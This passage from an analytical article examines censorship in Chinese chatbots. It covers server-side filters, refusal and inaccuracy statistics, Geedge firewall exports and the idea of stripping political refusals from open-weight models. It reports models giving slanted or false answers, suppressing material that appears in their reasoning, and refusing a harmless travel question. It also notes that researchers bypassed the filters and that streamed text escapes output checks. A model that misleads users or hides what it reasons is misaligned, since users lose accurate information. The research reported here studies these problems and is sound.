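4. The page ended up showing only a notice about a connection problem and a warning that the output might contain "inappropriate content".

The answer was correct and contained no criticism. Xi's name alone may have set off the filter, which is how Ablove and colleagues explain DeepSeek's frequent blocking of the same question.

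A chatbot writes its answer piece by piece, so users would have to wait if a company checked the whole answer before sending it. Alibaba's server therefore sent text to the browser before checking it, and the page then hid that text.

In a more revealing case from the slides for the conference talk, Ablove and colleagues show that Qwen, when asked about mass surveillance in China, found pages from Human Rights Watch and Wikipedia and wrote about a mobile app that the authorities in Xinjiang used to enforce arbitrary detentions. The service then hid the answer. Alignment training had not stopped the model from writing about the subject, so Brown's idea of self-censorship does not explain this case.

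DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat sometimes stopped between these two stages, after the search had finished but before any answer appeared. By then the server had sent the browser a list of links, some of them to sites that the Great Firewall blocks, including Xiao's China Digital Times. When searches returned Xiao's site, Qwen blocked only one of 20 answers, while DeepSeek blocked seven of 11.

The researchers bypassed the input and output filters for every question the filters had blocked, so the filters are a weaker barrier to a determined user than to a casual one.

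### Counting DeepSeek's blocks

Output blocking was much less consistent than input blocking. Of 349 output-blocked questions, only 29 were blocked in all five runs. A model words its answer differently each time, and only some versions contain what triggers the filter. There were only 240 questions, so the total of 349 must count some of them more than once, for different services. The published breakdown of the 29 by service adds up to 32, but this small discrepancy doesn't change the finding.

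This inconsistency explains why the DeepSeek service blocked 37% of the questions (88 of 240) but only 19% of the trials (230 of 1,200). A question counts as blocked if DeepSeek blocked it at least once in five runs. On average, it blocked each of the 88 questions 2.6 times.

A fairly weak filter will block at least one answer to many questions if a researcher asks each question five times. If the filter has a one-in-three chance of blocking each answer, the chance that it misses all five is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%, so about 87% of such questions would count as blocked. The 19% figure is the better guide to what happens when someone asks one of these questions once, while the 37% figure shows the share of questions that were at risk of being blocked.

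Ablove and colleagues also appear to mislabel 143 of DeepSeek's blocks, spread over 70 questions, as input blocks. But 143 is 62.2% of 230, the same share they give elsewhere for DeepSeek's output blocking. Blocking 70 questions on input in all five runs would have produced 350 blocks. The 143 are almost certainly output blocks, which means that DeepSeek more often withdrew an answer than refused the question at the start.

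These figures describe one week in March 2025, and the services kept changing. Baidu-Chat, for example, began to host DeepSeek's models. Global Voices quotes Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, on a later version of DeepSeek's R1 model. Four months earlier, R1 had given a detailed answer to a question about China's territorial disputes in the South China Sea, but the update was "more tight-lipped" and defended China's official position more strongly.

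### Slanted answers

Ablove and colleagues came across the effects of alignment training without setting out to measure them. DeepSeek gave the same polite refusal 36 times, each time as a complete answer with no sign of outside blocking. When they asked Qwen in Simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had lost his post, one of its five answers denied that he had been dismissed and called the change a normal rotation of officials. The other four mentioned reports of an extramarital affair. The researchers conclude that alignment is still too unreliable to satisfy the Chinese government by itself.

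But even an occasional slanted answer can mislead the person who gets it, and removing a model's refusals does not necessarily remove the slant. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) describes a test of an "uncensored" version of DeepSeek. When asked in Chinese for the death toll of the Wenchuan earthquake and other sensitive figures, the model searched only for official data. It found no "accurate" statistics on Taiwanese identity, although institutions in Taiwan regularly poll people on it, and instead repeated Beijing's claim to the island.

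*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) compared DeepSeek's answers with its reasoning, the working text that the model generates first. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was missing or reworded in the answer. The model suppressed references to government accountability and civic mobilisation, and occasionally amplified language in line with state propaganda. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) reported in *Controlling information in the age of AI* that DeepSeek and Baidu did not answer its questions about their data sources and moderation policies.

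The block counts in Xiao's study cannot test what he told Congress in 2024 about chatbots and patriotism. They could fall as alignment training improves, because a model that never writes a forbidden sentence leaves nothing for the output filter to block. Doubao's low total of 14 could mean that ByteDance allows more, or that it has trained its model more thoroughly.

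## Influence, export and resistance: his position in 2026

In July 2026 Xiao told Radio Free Asia that AI had made the Communist Party's control harder to notice and easier to export, and he suggested a way to use China's own models against that control. Quotations from the interview are translated from Chinese. The US government funds the broadcaster, which has a stake in the contest he described. At the 2024 House hearing, Raja Krishnamoorthi argued that more money for such broadcasters would weaken Chinese support for aggression towards neighbours.

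### From suppressing dissent to shaping thought

Xiao said the party's influence on people's thinking had "suddenly become more subtle". A chatbot gives users an answer in the form they asked for, and they come to rely on it in their everyday thinking. He said consumerism, social Darwinism and nationalism tied to the party could spread this way. For instance, a student who asks for help with a history essay might absorb the party's view of the past.

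He also said China was moving rapidly from digital authoritarianism towards digital totalitarianism. Under digital authoritarianism, someone who keeps quiet can mostly think as they like, but under digital totalitarianism the state also uses technology to shape what people think and how they live.

Xiao has used the term "digital totalitarian state" since his 2019 Senate testimony, well before chatbots were common. In 2024 he told the House Select Committee on the CCP that the party was giving the world a blueprint for one. His 2026 argument adds that chatbots help to bring such a state about. He has not said what would show that China had become one, which makes his claim about how fast this is happening hard to check.

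In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, February 2026), Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones, all from 2023 or 2025, to see whether they answered differently. They used 145 questions about Chinese politics, which they had compiled in June 2023 from Human Rights Watch reports, events that censors had removed from social media, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked each model the full set 100 times, in random order, except Baidu's Ernie Bot, which they asked fewer times.

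When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

Pan and Xu then asked every model except Ernie Bot the same questions in English. If the refusals came only from censored Chinese training text, they should largely disappear in English. Every model refused less often in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups also narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability does not explain it. Companies' efforts to obey the rules are the most likely cause, though Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove it.

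False answers matter more to Xiao's argument than refusals because they are harder to notice. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers in Chinese were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The GPT models also gave inaccurate answers, so some of the Chinese models' errors may come from knowing little about the subject.

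Other tests also found that slanted answers can be more common than silence. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara put more than 600 sensitive questions to DeepSeek's R1. Fewer than 2% produced no answer, while more than 11% of the answers did not match the model's reasoning or the question, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI*.

These studies measured the answers and did not test whether people believed them. A false answer changes someone's mind only if they ask the question, trust the reply and do not learn otherwise elsewhere. Pan and Xu expect politically informed users to ask sensitive questions mainly to test the system, and to learn little from the result. False answers could do more harm to people looking for basic background. Even long exposure to censorship does not guarantee belief. Most students in Chen and Yang's experiment did not fully trust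 the central government, although they had grown up with censored media.

Xiao's mechanism is still plausible. Pan and Xu cite experiments in which conversations with a model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and in which biased models influenced political decisions. A direct test would randomly assign people to use a censored or an uncensored chatbot for several months and then compare their views.

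American models do not avoid the problem entirely. Fortune (2026) reports a study in *Nature* which found that Chinese state-controlled media enters AI training data and can influence answers about China. The researchers described this as "effectively laundering government-manipulated content into ostensibly objective text". Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found them more than twice as likely to refuse to criticise governments that restrict political speech as to refuse to criticise freer ones. These findings support Xiao's point about subtle influence, but they make his distinction between the free world's models and China's less clear.

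### How far enforcement reaches

Totalitarian control also has to reach into private life. As written, China's Ethnic Unity Law, which took effect in mid-2026, does this. It makes Mandarin the basic language of teaching and forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity.

In *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law*, Lopez and Ottinger (2026) expect AI to help enforce the law in three ways. It would police content by detecting, deleting and reporting forbidden material. It would learn minority languages from data the state has collected. It would also write material the state wants people to see and intelligence on people the state wants to watch.

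They find the policing weaker than many observers assume. The models they tested still wrote hate speech in Kazakh and Mongolian when asked. The state has made progress in collecting language data, but this has not yet improved the commercial models that people use. This is only indirect evidence about the police, who may have better software, and a model that writes hate speech in Kazakh might still recognise it in someone else's post. But it is consistent with the job advertisements for censors who can read Uyghur or Tibetan. AI was already producing some content before the law took effect, which is closer to what Xiao fears. For now, there is clearer evidence that the state wants to control private life than that it can.

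### Cheap models abroad

Xiao expects Chinese AI to spread this influence abroad. He said Chinese models had reached the world's leading level, and that people who did not want to pay for American ones would use them.

In March 2026, ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, published evidence that Chinese AI apps and models were popular. In an August 2025 ranking by the American investment firm a16z, 22 of the 50 most used generative AI apps were Chinese, and 19 of those had most of their users outside China. In the second half of 2025, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and Z.AI were consistently among the ten most used developers on OpenRouter, an online marketplace for models.

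Evidence of how widely American businesses use Chinese models is mixed. Martin Casado, a partner at a16z, said 80% of the startups that approached his firm used a Chinese open model. Ramp, a financial services company with more than 50,000 American business customers, estimated that only 0.1% of US businesses subscribed to DeepSeek. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Casado was describing only startups seeking investment and Ramp's estimate leaves out businesses that download a model for free.

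Use of Chinese AI does not always bring political influence. The app ranking gives photo editors the same weight as chatbots, and customers using a shop's chatbot are more likely to ask about their orders than about Tiananmen. ChinaFile reports that DeepSeek's censorship applies mainly to its own app and website, which also store users' data in China. A company that runs the model itself avoids that data storage and most of the censorship, although some bias remains.

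Censorship can also affect questions that don't seem political. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. They warn that foreign companies could pass such censorship on to their customers without noticing. Xiao is right that Chinese models have spread widely, but nobody has yet measured how much this changes what foreign users think.

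### Firewalls for other governments

People can avoid a chatbot more easily than a firewall that their government has bought. Xiao's main example in 2026 was Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that Fang Binxing, the "father of the Great Firewall", helped to found in 2018. More than 100,000 of its internal documents leaked in 2025, and several newsrooms and rights groups spent months examining them before publishing their findings that September. *Investigation reveals that a Chinese company is allegedly exporting censorship technologies* (Baumann, 2025) named Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Ethiopia among the clients and identified links to companies in Europe.

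The system in Myanmar, where the army seized power in February 2021, shows what these governments are buying. Justice For Myanmar's *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025) traces Geedge equipment to 26 data centres belonging to 13 telecommunications companies. In each centre, Geedge's machines inspect, filter and log traffic from the fibre-optic line. They use deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of traffic as well as its destination. If they cannot decrypt a message, they can still record details such as which app a person is using.

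The records go to two command centres, in Yangon and Naypyidaw, where the junta's cyber security agency can set blocking rules for the whole country. Geedge gave the agency a list of 55 priority apps to block, including the messaging app Signal and popular VPNs. The system can also locate a mobile phone user in real time by identifying the cell the phone is connected to.

Justice For Myanmar is an activist group that campaigns for sanctions on Geedge, but the other members of the investigation had the same files. The internet provider Frontiir denied having Geedge equipment, but Justice For Myanmar and InterSecLab, the research group that handled the technical analysis, concluded from the documents that the denial was false.

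Xiao had given a different account in 2024. He told the House committee that the United States had sanctioned the China National Electronics Import and Export Corporation (CEIEC) in November 2020 for supplying Venezuela with a version of the Great Firewall. He said "the same company" had provided Myanmar's new system for decrypting traffic and blocking VPNs.

He was right about the sanctions but wrong about Myanmar. A month before he testified, Justice For Myanmar's *The Myanmar junta's partners in digital surveillance and censorship* (2024) had identified the web filter as Geedge's, and the leaked licences, network diagrams and installation records confirm this. CEIEC supplied a separate system for tracking people's locations.

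Xiao may have confused the companies because Fang is connected to both. Fang co-founded Geedge and was chief scientist of CEIEC's state-owned parent company, though Xiao called him chief scientist of CEIEC itself. Xiao's broader point still holds, since a designer of China's firewall did help to export one. But Xiao was also asking Congress for sanctions, and he named the wrong supplier in his testimony. By 2026 he was identifying Geedge as the supplier.

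The interview contains two further claims about these exports, both paraphrased by the reporter. The first is that client countries hand data directly to China for analysis. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) partly supports this. InterSecLab found that Geedge staff in China manage the systems remotely, and that the company shares data about its clients' internet users with students at a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. This shows that foreign users' data reaches China, but not that Chinese intelligence agencies use it.

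The other claim is that Chinese experts monitor dissidents for Myanmar's government. According to Justice For Myanmar, Geedge technicians install equipment, train local staff and maintain the system, but the junta's own agency operates it. This is still serious help, because the junta arrests people for what they post online.

Such help also comes from outside China. In 2020, before the coup, Myanmar's state telecommunications company worked with the Israeli firm Cognyte on equipment for tapping calls. Frontiir has received $26 million from Britain's development finance institution. But Justice For Myanmar considers Geedge the most important company in the junta's control of the internet. Geedge also tests its products in Xinjiang, Fujian and Jiangsu, according to Global Voices, so its work abroad may improve censorship within China too.

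### "Like water" and AI jiu-jitsu

Xiao does not think civil society can match a state of this size in a direct confrontation. He told Radio Free Asia that resistance should be "like water", finding the cracks in the machine and being everywhere but impossible to grasp. The phrase is best known from the Hong Kong protests of 2019, whose participants took it from the actor Bruce Lee.

One such crack is the leak of source code for Geedge Networks' firewall. *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak* (Ablove, Walker and colleagues, 2026) is the first code analysis of a core firewall component in a national censorship system. Its findings can help developers of circumvention tools understand what the firewall can and cannot do. Anna Ablove had also worked with Xiao on the chatbot study.

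AI jiu-jitsu applies the same idea to language models. In jiu-jitsu, a fighter uses an opponent's weight and momentum against them. A Chinese company pays for the computing power and data needed to train a model, adds political training and releases the result as an open-weight model. Other people can then change their copies to stop them refusing political questions. Xiao said this would restore the model's own abilities, and that researchers were already working on it. He suggested that global markets for Chinese AI might become markets for free AI.

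The idea improves on his 2024 call for decentralised AI because it explains who would pay to train the models. It is also technically realistic. Within weeks of R1's release, the American company Perplexity offered a version it said it had modified to remove political censorship and pro-Beijing bias.

However, a modified copy does not change the original service, so people in China who open DeepSeek's app still get the company's model and its filters. They would have to obtain the modified version, which would be as hard to distribute as a VPN. Unlike a VPN, it can then run offline, but a phone or an ordinary laptop can run only a small model. A service running a larger one abroad would again have to get through the firewall.

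Removing refusals also cannot bring back missing facts, and it can leave a slant behind, as China Media Project's test showed. Whoever retrains the model must still decide which answers are better, although Xiao's description suggests that a neutral model lies underneath the political training. Activists could correct some errors with material from archives such as China Digital Times. They would need to show users what they had changed, or they would be asking for the same blind trust that worries Xiao in the case of Chinese chatbots.

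AI jiu-jitsu therefore has its best prospects outside China, among businesses, universities and Chinese-speaking communities that can freely choose which version to run. It also depends on Chinese companies continuing to release their models. James Wang, a technology investor whom ChinaFile interviewed, thinks the companies could become less open if they gain a significant lead. Beijing has so far promoted open models as China's benefit to the world, and ChinaFile found no clear sign that the government worries about how easily others can remove the censorship. If activists turned those models into a serious political threat, the government would have a reason to stop companies from releasing new ones.
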